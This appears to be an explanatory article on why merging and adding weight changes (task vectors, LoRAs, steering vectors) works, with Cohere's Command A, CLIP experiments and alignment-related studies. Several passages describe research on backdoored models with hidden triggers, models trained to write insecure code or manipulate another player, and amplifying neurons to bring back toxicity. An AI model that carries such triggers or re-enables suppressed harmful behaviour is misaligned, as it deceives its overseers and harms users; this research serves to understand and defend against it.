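Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, made merging central to training its model Command A. According to its technical report, *Command A* (2025), separate teams trained expert models in areas such as coding, reasoning, long documents and safety. Cohere merged these experts after supervised fine-tuning, trained new experts from the merged model with preference data, and then merged those.

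Cohere used plain weighted averages and searched for the weights by manual trial and error. It also tried SLERP and task vectors, but found no significant improvement to justify the extra complexity. Giving an expert model more weight usually improved the merged model in that expert's field, but the losses elsewhere were much harder to predict. Merging took little work, and most of the effort went into testing each candidate, because the company used about 500 separate measures.

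Some experts made others worse when merged. Cohere calls these cases "collisions" and looked for them by repeating the merge with one expert left out at a time. Even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data could cause a collision. Cohere therefore started every expert from the same instruction-following model and included a little data from other fields in each expert's training. It concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than how good each one was on its own. Academic researchers who merge downloaded models can't make these changes, because the models are already trained.

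Cohere trained the safety expert on supervised examples to teach it when to refuse, and on preference pairs to keep it helpful. It found the preference training crucial for limiting over-refusal. But Cohere didn't rely on the merge to preserve alignment, and followed the last merge with a "polishing" stage of further fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, partly to repair faults that merging had introduced. It reasoned that alignment with human preferences, unlike a skill such as coding, affects every aspect of a model's behaviour, and it found that polishing did more than any other stage to make the model respond safely and helpfully.

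The finished model gave safe answers to 70.4% of the prompts in Cohere's own safety test, compared with 30.2% for an earlier Cohere model and 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It refused 1.1% of harmless requests on a public test and 7.1% on a harder internal one. Cohere measured these scores after polishing, so they don't show how much of the safety expert's training survived the merge.

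## Why do added weight changes produce added behaviours?

Part of the reason is that fine-tuning changes a network's weights only slightly. When weight changes are small, the network's output changes almost in proportion to them, so the effects of two changes add up. Tests on image models show that this can't be the whole explanation. Each task vector must also have little effect on inputs from other tasks, and networks seem to acquire this property during pre-training.

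### Small changes add up

A network with two weights can show when effects add. Its first layer multiplies the input by a, and its second multiplies the result by b. With a = 2, b = 3 and an input of 1, the output is 6.

| Change to the weights | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| a + 0.1 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| b + 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| a + 0.1 and b + 0.1 | 6.51 | +0.51 |
| a + 1 | 9 | +3 |
| b + 1 | 8 | +2 |
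| a + 1 and b + 1 | 12 | +6 |
| a − 1 and b − 1 | 2 | −4 |

The effects of the small changes add almost exactly, with an extra 0.01 that is the product of the two changes. When the changes are ten times larger, this product is a hundred times larger, and the combined effect is 6 instead of 5. Subtracting the changes also no longer has the exact opposite effect of adding them. Adding 1 to both weights raises the output by 6, but subtracting 1 from both lowers it by only 4.

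For a network of any size, the corresponding approximation is the first-order Taylor expansion:

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ·∇f(x)

Here f(x; θ) is the output for input x with weights θ. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast that output changes as each weight moves away from its pre-trained value. With two task vectors and their scaling coefficients, the expansion becomes

f(x; θ_pre + λτ + λ′τ′) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + λτ·∇f(x) + λ′τ′·∇f(x)

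In a network that is exactly linear in its weights, the effects of different task vectors add, doubling a vector's coefficient doubles its effect, and subtracting a vector reverses its effect.

Even in a linear network, though, two skills can spoil each other. The formula adds the effect of τ′ to every input, so a vector for reading digits might change the model's answers about cars. How much it does so depends on the neural tangent kernel:

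k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

A training step on input x′ moves the weights by c∇f(x′) for some number c. According to the expansion, this changes the output for x by c·k(x, x′). The kernel therefore measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. If it is close to zero between digits and cars, fine-tuning on digits will hardly change the outputs for cars.

### Adding vectors as joint training

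Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, explain addition by looking at the training process. Suppose fine-tuning consists of one step of gradient descent on a whole dataset. If g_A is the gradient of the loss on task A and η is the step size, the task vector for A is −ηg_A. The vector for task B is −ηg_B, and their sum is

−η(g_A + g_B)

If two task vectors each come from one gradient step of size η from the same starting weights, their sum equals one step of training on both tasks at once, with the two losses added together. Scaling the sum by λ is the same as training jointly with a step size of λη.

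After more steps, the match is only approximate. In joint training, the second step starts from weights that have already moved for both tasks, whereas in separate training each model has moved only for its own. Let the matrix H_A describe how g_A changes as the weights move, and H_B do the same for g_B. After two steps with λ = 1, the sum of the separate vectors differs from the result of joint training by

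−η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

plus smaller terms. Each term in the brackets is the effect that moving the weights for one task would have had on the other task's gradient. The difference is small if the steps are small or the gradients change slowly.

Experiments on image classifiers fit this account. Over the first five passes through the data, the gradients had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass. Models merged after a single pass did about as well as models merged after full training. But the exact result assumes one step per pass, and real fine-tuning takes many small steps, usually with a more complex optimiser. Joint training can also fail when tasks conflict, so a merged model that resembles a jointly trained one may still do poorly on some of its tasks.

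### Testing the linear explanation

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the linear explanation on CLIP, the image model from the original task-arithmetic experiments. They fine-tuned it on the same eight tasks, then applied the resulting task vectors to a linear approximation of the network. On single tasks, this approximation was much less accurate than the real network, so ordinary fine-tuning must rely on non-linear effects.

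Addition and negation might still have used only the linear part of each vector, so both operations were also tested. The table shows the results for the smallest model, with the best coefficient for each version.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Addition: accuracy on eight tasks | Addition: share of specialist accuracy | Negation: target accuracy | Negation: ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 48.4% | – | 48.4% | 63.4% |
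| Real network | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Linear formula, same vectors | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| Linear formula, vectors trained for it | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 60.8% |

Adding all eight vectors raised the real network's accuracy by 23.0 points but the linear version's by only 8.7, so the linear part of the vectors accounts for well under half of the gain. On the largest model, ViT-L/14, it accounts for about half.

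With negation, by contrast, the linear version forgot the target tasks more thoroughly, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. One likely reason is that subtraction exactly reverses addition in the linear formula, but not in the real network or the example with two weights.

Adding the vectors also left the linear version with a larger share of its specialists' accuracy, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues interpret as a sign of less interference. But this measure favours the linear version because its specialists were weaker. With the vectors added, the linear version scored 57.1%, which was 81.9% of its specialists' accuracy, so those specialists averaged about 70%. The pre-trained model would therefore score nearly 70% on this measure without any task vector, but only a little over 50% if compared with the real network's specialists.

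Training the linear version directly gave the best results on both operations, as the last row shows, but a linearised model takes two or three times as long to run and needs about twice the memory to train. The overview *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the method can't be used on models that have already been fine-tuned. For addition, its advantage also shrank from 5.1 points on the smallest CLIP model to 3.4 on the largest. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight in a larger network has to move less to fit the same data, which keeps the network closer to linear.

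Language models aren't linear as a whole either, but their parts nearly are. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights for maths, coding and translation. They moved the weights gradually from the base model to each fine-tuned one and checked whether the outputs changed in proportion. The outputs of the whole models were far from proportional, but those of single layers, and of the blocks within them, were close to it when given the same inputs. Similarly, the output of the network with two weights is proportional to a or b when the other is fixed, but it isn't linear when both change.

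Penalising distance from the pre-trained weights can make fine-tuning more linear, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. With the penalty, their upper bound on how far the weights can move levels off instead of growing in proportion to training time. However, their guarantee that the model stays close to its linear version still weakens as training continues, and too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task well.

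### Weight disentanglement

Since linearity doesn't explain the results, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a different condition, weight disentanglement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs, and no input belongs to two tasks. A network is weight-disentangled if, for the coefficients in use,

f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ_pre + λ_tτ_t) for every input x of task t

and the output equals f(x; θ_pre) for inputs that belong to none of the tasks. For example, take a model with one vector for cars and another for digits. Given a car, it should answer exactly as it would with the car vector alone. Given a dog, it should answer as the pre-trained model would.

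A linear network is not necessarily disentangled. It adds up the effects of all the vectors on every input, so the digit vector can still change its answers on cars. In a disentangled network, the digit vector has no effect on cars, but the network need not be linear, so doubling the car vector may not double its effect on them. A disentangled network can also perform poorly. If the car vector gives poor answers on cars by itself, the network will give the same poor answers on them after we add the digit vector.

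The disentanglement error measures how far a pair of task vectors falls short of this condition:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁), f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ_pre + λ₂τ₂), f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of each task. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two predicted classes differ and 0 if they match. If the digit vector changes the prediction for 6 of 100 cars, and the car vector changes it for 3 of 100 digits, the error is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. An error of zero means neither vector changed any prediction on the other task's inputs. A change from a wrong answer to a right one still adds to the error, but a change too small to alter the predicted class does not.

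Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues calculated this error for coefficients between −3 and 3. It was low near the pre-trained weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. The example with two weights suggests why, since the interaction between two changes is roughly proportional to their product. Doubling both coefficients therefore doubles each separate effect but quadruples the interaction. The linear formula has no interaction term, and the low-error region was larger for the linear version.

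This helps explain why the best coefficient is usually below 1, and why task arithmetic works better after short fine-tuning with small steps. The size of the whole edit λτ matters, rather than whether λ is below 1, so a vector from very brief training can be used with a larger coefficient.

The low-error region was also larger in bigger CLIP models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a similar region in T5-Base, a language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews and answer questions. However, measurements on other language models, covered in a later section, show that effects don't always add.

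### What pre-training contributes

Explaining task arithmetic by weight disentanglement comes close to restating that task arithmetic works. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that weight disentanglement describes the desired outcome but not its cause. A fuller explanation has to cover why some networks have this property and others don't.

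Much of the effect depends on pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights. The smallest network averaged 5.3% accuracy on the eight tasks before training and 48.5% after separate fine-tuning on each. Adding the eight vectors to the untrained network gave only 5.5%.

The linear version of the random network also failed, falling from 27.8% on single tasks to 3.8% after addition. Effects add exactly in a linear network, so non-linearity can't be the cause, and the vectors must have changed the answers on one another's inputs. This agrees with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that shared random weights aren't enough.

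The kind of pre-training may also matter. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, the sum of the eight vectors kept only 52.2% of specialist accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a CLIP model of the same size. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ImageNet network also needed a new final layer for each task.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues broke CLIP's neural tangent kernel down into eigenfunctions, the basic patterns that the linear version of CLIP combines to produce its answers. The eigenfunctions used to classify satellite photographs were much stronger on satellite photographs than on cars. This difference was much weaker in a network with random weights. Pre-training apparently separates the two kinds of image enough that training on one has little effect on the other. How it does so is still an open question.

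Adding weight changes may also work partly because a well-trained network already does many tasks fairly well, so fine-tuning needs to make only small changes. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) derives limits on the harm from adding vectors, and these limits are tighter when fine-tuning has less to improve.

### Training for disentanglement

Two methods from 2026 try to produce disentangled vectors during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues consider a network disentangled when different tasks use different internal features, which they identify with the columns of its weight matrices. If cars and digits depend on different columns, fine-tuning on digits can leave the car columns unchanged.

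Liu and colleagues prove that such a network would have its columns for different tasks at right angles, and they find that the angles between columns in CLIP cluster around 90 degrees. The CLIP result is weak evidence, because random columns are also nearly at right angles, and random networks can't do task arithmetic. Liu and colleagues treat right angles only as a clue, and only in a well-trained network.

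Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

penalty = Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers, ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to one another and have length 1. When eight task vectors were added to the largest CLIP model, the penalty raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%.

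The merged model also matched its specialists, keeping 100.1% of their accuracy, compared with 89.2% without the penalty. But these figures imply that the penalty lowered the specialists' accuracy from about 94% to about 88%, so OrthoReg seems to reduce interference partly by limiting what each specialist learns. The merged model is still better than one made without the penalty, which is what matters to a developer who wants only one model. The proof that the penalty reduces interference assumes the linear formula, which ordinary CLIP fine-tuning doesn't follow closely.

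Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise the interference more directly. In a linear network, adding τ changes the output for another task's input x by τ·∇f(x). For a single output, the average of the square of this change over that task's inputs is

τᵀGτ, where G is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

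A developer can calculate G once and share it instead of the data, which is useful when the data is private. G has a row and a column for every weight, far too many to store in full, so the method approximates each layer's part of G with two much smaller matrices. These can be estimated from about 128 examples per task.

With the penalty, adding eight vectors to the smallest CLIP model with a coefficient of 1 gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for linear fine-tuning without the penalty and 32.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Searching for a better coefficient raised the penalised model's accuracy only to 86.0%, so the search is almost unnecessary. The benefit was smaller on six language tasks with T5-Base, where the penalty raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%. Both the penalty and OrthoReg have to be used during fine-tuning, so they can't help someone who is merging finished models. Porrello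 and colleagues' penalty also requires knowing in advance which other tasks to protect.

### When tasks overlap or conflict

An unwanted trait may share much with abilities that a developer wants to keep. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out how such relationships affect addition and negation in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their network has one layer and chooses between two labels.

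In their theory, each input is a collection of tokens. Some tokens carry a pattern μ, some carry its opposite −μ, and the rest are irrelevant to the label. The label is +1 if μ outnumbers −μ, and −1 if −μ outnumbers μ. Tasks A and B have patterns μ_A and μ_B, each of length 1, and their relationship is

ρ = μ_A·μ_B

The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ is 0, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. The edited model is θ_pre + τ_A + λτ_B.

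A simplified calculation shows why ρ matters. Suppose fine-tuning on A makes the network respond to μ_A with strength 1. Because the patterns overlap, it also responds to μ_B with strength ρ. Adding λτ_B then gives

response to A's pattern = 1 + λρ

response to B's pattern = ρ + λ

If ρ is 0, the model learns both tasks when λ is 1, and a negative λ makes its response to B negative without affecting A.

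If ρ is 0.8, the vector for A already produces most of the response to B, so λ = 0.2 is enough to teach both. But reducing the response to B to zero requires λ = −0.8, which also cuts the response to A to 0.36. If ρ is −0.8, a negative λ weakens B and strengthens A. Teaching both is impossible, because raising the response to B to 1 requires λ = 1.8, which makes the response to A negative.

Li and colleagues prove similar results for their non-linear network. Addition works for irrelevant or aligned tasks if λ is at least about 1 − ρ and not too large. Negation works for irrelevant or contradictory tasks, within limits on λ. For aligned tasks, their guarantee that B stays unlearned holds only if the overlap is limited and λ is zero or slightly positive, which means nothing is subtracted.

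They illustrated this with Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Both tasks were to say whether a digit is odd or even. In A's data, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In B's data, the share of odd digits that were red, and of even digits that were green, was 50% for irrelevant tasks, 90% for aligned tasks and 5% for contradictory tasks. They tried values of λ from −1 to 2 and chose the one with the highest combined accuracy for addition and the one with the largest gap between A and B for negation.

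| | Irrelevant | Aligned | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: best λ | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Addition: accuracy on A / B | 91.8% / 88.4% | 95.6% / 92.5% | 79.5% / 62.5% |
| Negation: best λ | −0.6 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Negation: accuracy on A / B | 95.0% / 50.3% | 95.2% / 90.5% | 94.2% / 5.0% |

Addition worked for irrelevant and aligned tasks but not for contradictory ones, as the theory predicts. The best negation reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 50.3% for irrelevant tasks, which is chance level, and to 5.0% for contradictory tasks. For aligned tasks, accuracy stayed at 90.5% because the best coefficient was zero, meaning that no subtraction the experimenters tested worked better than leaving the vector out.

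A model with 5% accuracy on a question with two answers is nearly always giving the opposite answer, so it hasn't just forgotten the task. This is probably because it judges by colour. A model that ignored the shapes of the digits and followed A's colour rule would score 95% on A, and 50%, 90% and 5% on B in the three cases. All the negation results are within one percentage point of these figures, so they may mostly reflect what the model learned from the vector for A and provide little evidence that subtraction removed anything.

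A test on text is more convincing because the model had already learned the material to be removed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They subtracted a vector made from the first Harry Potter book alone. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Subtraction reduced the model's reproduction of the closely related second book almost as much as that of the first.

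For an alignment trait, the equivalent would be losing a useful ability that resembles the unwanted one. Damirchi and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by removing the shared part of their toxic vector.

The theory also suggests why low-rank vectors can work. If a task depends on one pattern, the network needs to respond to only one direction, so a rank-one change is nearly enough. More complicated tasks would need a higher rank, though probably still far below the size of the weight matrices. In the Phi-1.5 experiment, a LoRA version of the vector gave results broadly similar to those of full fine-tuning.

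### What the theory leaves out

The theory covers a model with one layer, one attention head and two labels, while real language models have dozens of layers, many heads and tens of thousands of possible next tokens. The theory also assumes that each task depends on a single clean pattern, and that two tasks overlap only as much as their patterns do. Nobody knows how to find such patterns for a trait like dishonesty. In their experiments, Li and colleagues instead estimated how the tasks were related by comparing the outputs of the fine-tuned models.

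The theory starts from random weights, which seems to conflict with the finding that task arithmetic fails in random networks. The two results are compatible if pre-training provides the patterns. Li and colleagues assume inputs that already consist of separate patterns, but a real network receives pixels or words and has to learn features that separate one task from another.

Both accounts also tie each task to particular features of the input. Weight disentanglement requires tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and Li and colleagues give each task its own input pattern. Toxicity isn't tied to particular inputs, so neither account directly explains why subtracting a toxicity vector worked on GPT-2.

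## Why does it work for a disposition that shows on every input?

The most likely reason is that training a model to show a disposition shifts its internal activations in much the same direction on every input. Researchers can scale this shift, reverse it or add it to another one. This accounts well for traits like recklessness, but refusal depends on what the user asks, so a fixed shift can't fully explain it. The model must also be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the evidence suggests that this ability largely survives fine-tuning.

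Weight disentanglement doesn't cover traits that show on every input, because its definition requires each task to have its own inputs. A malice vector is supposed to change answers on every subject, and under that definition, all of these changes count as interference.

### A LoRA as a fixed push

A LoRA of rank r adds B(Ax) to the output of a layer whose input is x. If a₁, …, a_r are the rows of A and b₁, …, b_r are the columns of B, then

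B(Ax) = (a₁·x)b₁ + … + (a_r·x)b_r

Each bᵢ is a fixed direction, and aᵢ·x is the strength of the push along it. The strengths normally depend on the input. But suppose Ax is close to the same list of numbers c for every input. Then

(W + BA)x ≈ Wx + v, where v = Bc

and the LoRA adds the same vector v every time. Multiplying the LoRA by λ gives λv, subtracting it gives −v, and a second LoRA of the same kind adds its own vector v′.

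A rank-one LoRA adds the vector b, multiplied by a·x, to a layer's output. If b = (1, 2) and a·x is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for three inputs, the LoRA adds (0.9, 1.8), (1, 2) and (1.1, 2.2), which are nearly the same. If a·x is instead 1 for harmful requests and 0 for everything else, the LoRA changes only the answers to harmful requests.

In the first case, the LoRA is in effect a steering vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector is the same as changing a layer's bias, the list of numbers that some layers add to their output regardless of the input. So a weight change can have exactly the same effect as a steering vector.

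### Evidence for the fixed push

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, came to this idea from a different puzzle. Models fine-tuned on narrow examples sometimes answer questions that the examples never addressed. The researchers reproduced four such cases with Google's Gemma 3 12B:

- **Risk.** The model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, without being told which was which. The test was whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious.
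- **Functions.** It learned to predict the outputs of a numerical function known only by a codename, and then had to describe the function.
- **Locations.** It learned distances and directions from an unnamed city to other cities, and then had to name the city.
- **Backdoor.** It learned to choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise, and then had to report that it had such a trigger.

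Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA on one layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A LoRA of this rank can add vectors in 64 independent directions, but in the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all of them lay along one line, even on the Trafalgar passage.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the LoRA with a single steering vector. In the same three tasks, vectors trained directly did at least as well as the LoRA. Vectors extracted from the LoRA also worked on the function task, but less reliably. For the cautious model, the extracted vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the original model already represents caution and uses that representation for many purposes, so steering in that direction changes behaviour well beyond the training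 examples.

These results are stronger evidence that the LoRA adds vectors along a single direction than that it adds the same vector on every input. The researchers compared the added vectors by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which is also 1 for two vectors that point in opposite directions. A LoRA that pushed towards risk on some inputs and away from it on others would pass this test. For functions and locations, they added the trained vector only at the codename, so where it is added depends on the input. The risk task is the closest to a general disposition, and for that task they added the vector only at the last token before the answer.

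In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the strength needs to vary. They used rank-one LoRAs, which can shift activations only along one line, so a fixed vector differs from them mainly in having a constant strength. They trained one model to make risky choices, one to write insecure code and two to manipulate another player into saying a secret word. The table shows how often each model correctly described what it had learned to do.

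| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one LoRA | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed vector extracted from the LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The fixed vectors reproduced nearly all of the effect. But the models were describing themselves, often in one word, and a fixed vector is well suited to changing a one-word answer. The test didn't measure whether the models could write insecure code, which requires putting a flaw in a suitable place.

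The vectors for risk and for insecure code were close to orthogonal, and neither had much effect in the other's setting. If the same holds for other traits, their vectors could be added without cancelling. Wang and colleagues found that repeated training runs on the function task gave quite different vectors that worked equally well, so low similarity between two vectors for the same trait doesn't show that one is wrong.

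### Why trait training favours a fixed push

A model seems to learn a fixed shift in activations when all its training examples have something in common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations across passages at each of the first five tokens. They then added a scaled-up version of this average to the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

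Removing this average shift from the fine-tuned models made them perform worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly prevented the shift from forming. This makes sense because a shift that helps on every malicious example would hurt on ordinary text, so training on both favors limiting it to the malicious examples.

Trait vectors usually come from models trained on examples that all show the trait, and such training suits a fixed push. A company's full alignment training covers many subjects and includes both refusals and helpful answers. The fixed-push account is therefore more convincing for a malice vector than for the difference between a chat model and its pre-trained base, which MergeAlign adds to domain-expert models.

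Research on image generation provides similar evidence. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tests how well fixed vectors and a LoRA of the same size reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning. The LoRA could adjust its strength to the input, but the researchers detected no advantage from this.

### How a fixed push can have selective effects

A model that refused everything would be useless, so refusal has to depend on the request. Applying the same shift to every input can still restore refusals if other parts of the network distinguish the requests. Suppose a model computes a danger score for each request and refuses if the score is above zero. A harmful request scores 2 and a harmless one scores −4. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, they become −1 and −7, and the model answers both. Adding 3 to every score restores the original values, so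 the model again refuses only the harmful request. Adding 8 instead gives 7 and 1, so the model refuses both.

This fits Chhabra and colleagues' finding that a refusal steering vector made their models refuse nearly all ordinary instructions. SPECTRA mostly avoids this over-refusal by making the push depend on the input. A fixed push also can't help if fine-tuning has destroyed the difference between the two scores.

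The backdoor task shows that adding a fixed vector can have a selective effect. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still chose the risky option with the trigger and the safe option without it on nearly all new examples of the kind it had trained on.

The researchers suggest that attention explains this. In an attention layer, each token has a query, and information flows to it from earlier tokens that match that query. The added vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger. Information that favours risk would then flow to the last token only when the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original queries in all the layers, the trigger stopped working, as this explanation predicts, but they call the evidence preliminary. The model failed the other half of the task, which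 was to report that it had a backdoor, but so did the LoRA.

A LoRA can also be selective without help from later layers. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each term (aᵢ·x)bᵢ as conditional steering, where aᵢ detects a pattern and bᵢ is the resulting push. This is the paper's hypothesis for how a LoRA could make a model more factual. A real LoRA probably combines fixed and conditional pushes, and the training data would affect the balance.

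### How preference training reduces toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced a similar push through individual neurons of GPT-2 Medium. Training the model with DPO to prefer clean continuations over toxic ones cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

About half of the work in each layer of GPT-2 is done by neurons that each respond to one pattern in the activations x. If neuron i responds to the pattern kᵢ and contributes the vector vᵢ, the neurons' combined output is

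m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

The function σ makes mᵢ large when x matches the pattern. Some neurons contribute vectors that make insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors, which had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. Instead, on prompts that used to produce toxic text, the activations shifted in a consistent direction, away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons.

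The shift came from tiny changes spread over many other neurons. In GPT-2, σ gives a small negative number rather than zero for most inactive neurons. Suppose 4,000 inactive neurons each have mᵢ = −0.1, and training moves each vᵢ by −0.001 along some direction. Each neuron contributes (−0.1)(−0.001) = 0.0001, and together they push the activations by 0.4. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, so the push can be similar across prompts. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that most of the vectors had moved opposite to the overall shift.

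Because the toxic neurons were still there, the researchers could bring the toxicity back. They multiplied the patterns kᵢ of just seven of them by ten, which made them respond more strongly, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

Lee also worked on a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), that corrected part of this account. The researchers set the 256 most toxic neurons in four models to their post-DPO activity levels and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect. Across the whole network, slightly more than half of the neurons had moved away from toxicity and the rest towards it, so the improvement was the net result of many opposing changes.

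In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues also tested how much a fixed push can do. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the activations, then subtracted the classifier's direction from the final layer's activations at every token. The last two columns give each intervention's reduction in toxicity as a share of DPO's, calculated from the reported scores.

| | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons | Fixed vector |
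|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 50% |

The fixed vector achieved between half and nearly all of DPO's reduction in toxicity, although it raised perplexity somewhat more. A vector fitted to imitate DPO might have done better. Because toxicity is a disposition that can appear in any text, these results give some support to the fixed-push account.

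Both studies looked at preference training, not subtracted task vectors. But the weight change from DPO is itself a task vector, and it works through very small changes to many weights. Subtracting a toxicity vector could plausibly move activations away from the toxic neurons in the same way.

### Does safety have its own region of weight space?

The arithmetic would be easy to explain and make safe if safety depended on a few directions in the weights that nothing else used. Developers could edit those directions, or keep later training from changing them, without affecting anything else. Several repair methods are based on a similar assumption. In their work on LSSF, Zhou and colleagues describe a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from the model's general abilities.

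Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They subtracted the weights of each pre-trained base from those of its aligned model, then used a singular value decomposition to find the leading directions of the difference. They did the same for models trained only on safe answers. If these directions are specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should affect them more than harmless fine-tuning does.

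Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers, then measured how much of each weight change lay along the leading directions. The shares were about equal for maths and for harm, and no larger than for random directions. But the part along the leading directions affected behaviour more than an equally large part along random ones. It improved maths more after maths training and increased harmfulness more after harmful training. They conclude that these directions carry general learning, and that models are simply sensitive to changes along them.

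They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. The table shows the results of keeping only the part of the weight change that lay in half of the available directions. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then a harmfulness score from 1 to 5.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Leading half of the alignment directions | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
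| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 60% / 2.16 | 55% / 1.80 | 52% / 1.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 73% / 1.99 | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 1.96 | 75% / 1.60 | 75% / 1.48 |

In the two smaller models, the alignment directions carried more of both the maths skill and the harm than random directions did. In the 7B model, they carried more of the harm but no more of the maths skill, which hints at some special connection to safety. But the differences are small, and the mixture made these models only slightly more harmful.

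Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether deleting these directions from a weight change would remove the harm and keep the skill. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they deleted random directions, but maths ability fell faster. This kind of filter would therefore be worse than deleting directions at random.

They also compared the subspaces that contain most of each weight change. The largest overlap was between maths training and harmful training, although alignment and harmful training would be expected to share the most because they push safety in opposite directions. One possible reason is that maths and harmful training started from the same aligned model, while alignment training started from the base model. But that can't explain the results for the models trained only on safe answers, where maths training overlapped most with the safety training itself.

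### Why a shared subspace can still be useful

LSSF restored refusals by adding a safety vector along a few directions, and it barely affected other abilities. This is compatible with the findings above because two weight changes can share a subspace without being similar. Suppose that, in a plane with two directions, maths training moves the weights by (3, 1) and harmful training moves them by (−1, 3). Training on both moves them by (2, 4). Deleting everything in the plane removes the maths along with the harm. Adding the safety vector (1, −3) cancels the harm and leaves the maths change of (3, 1) intact.

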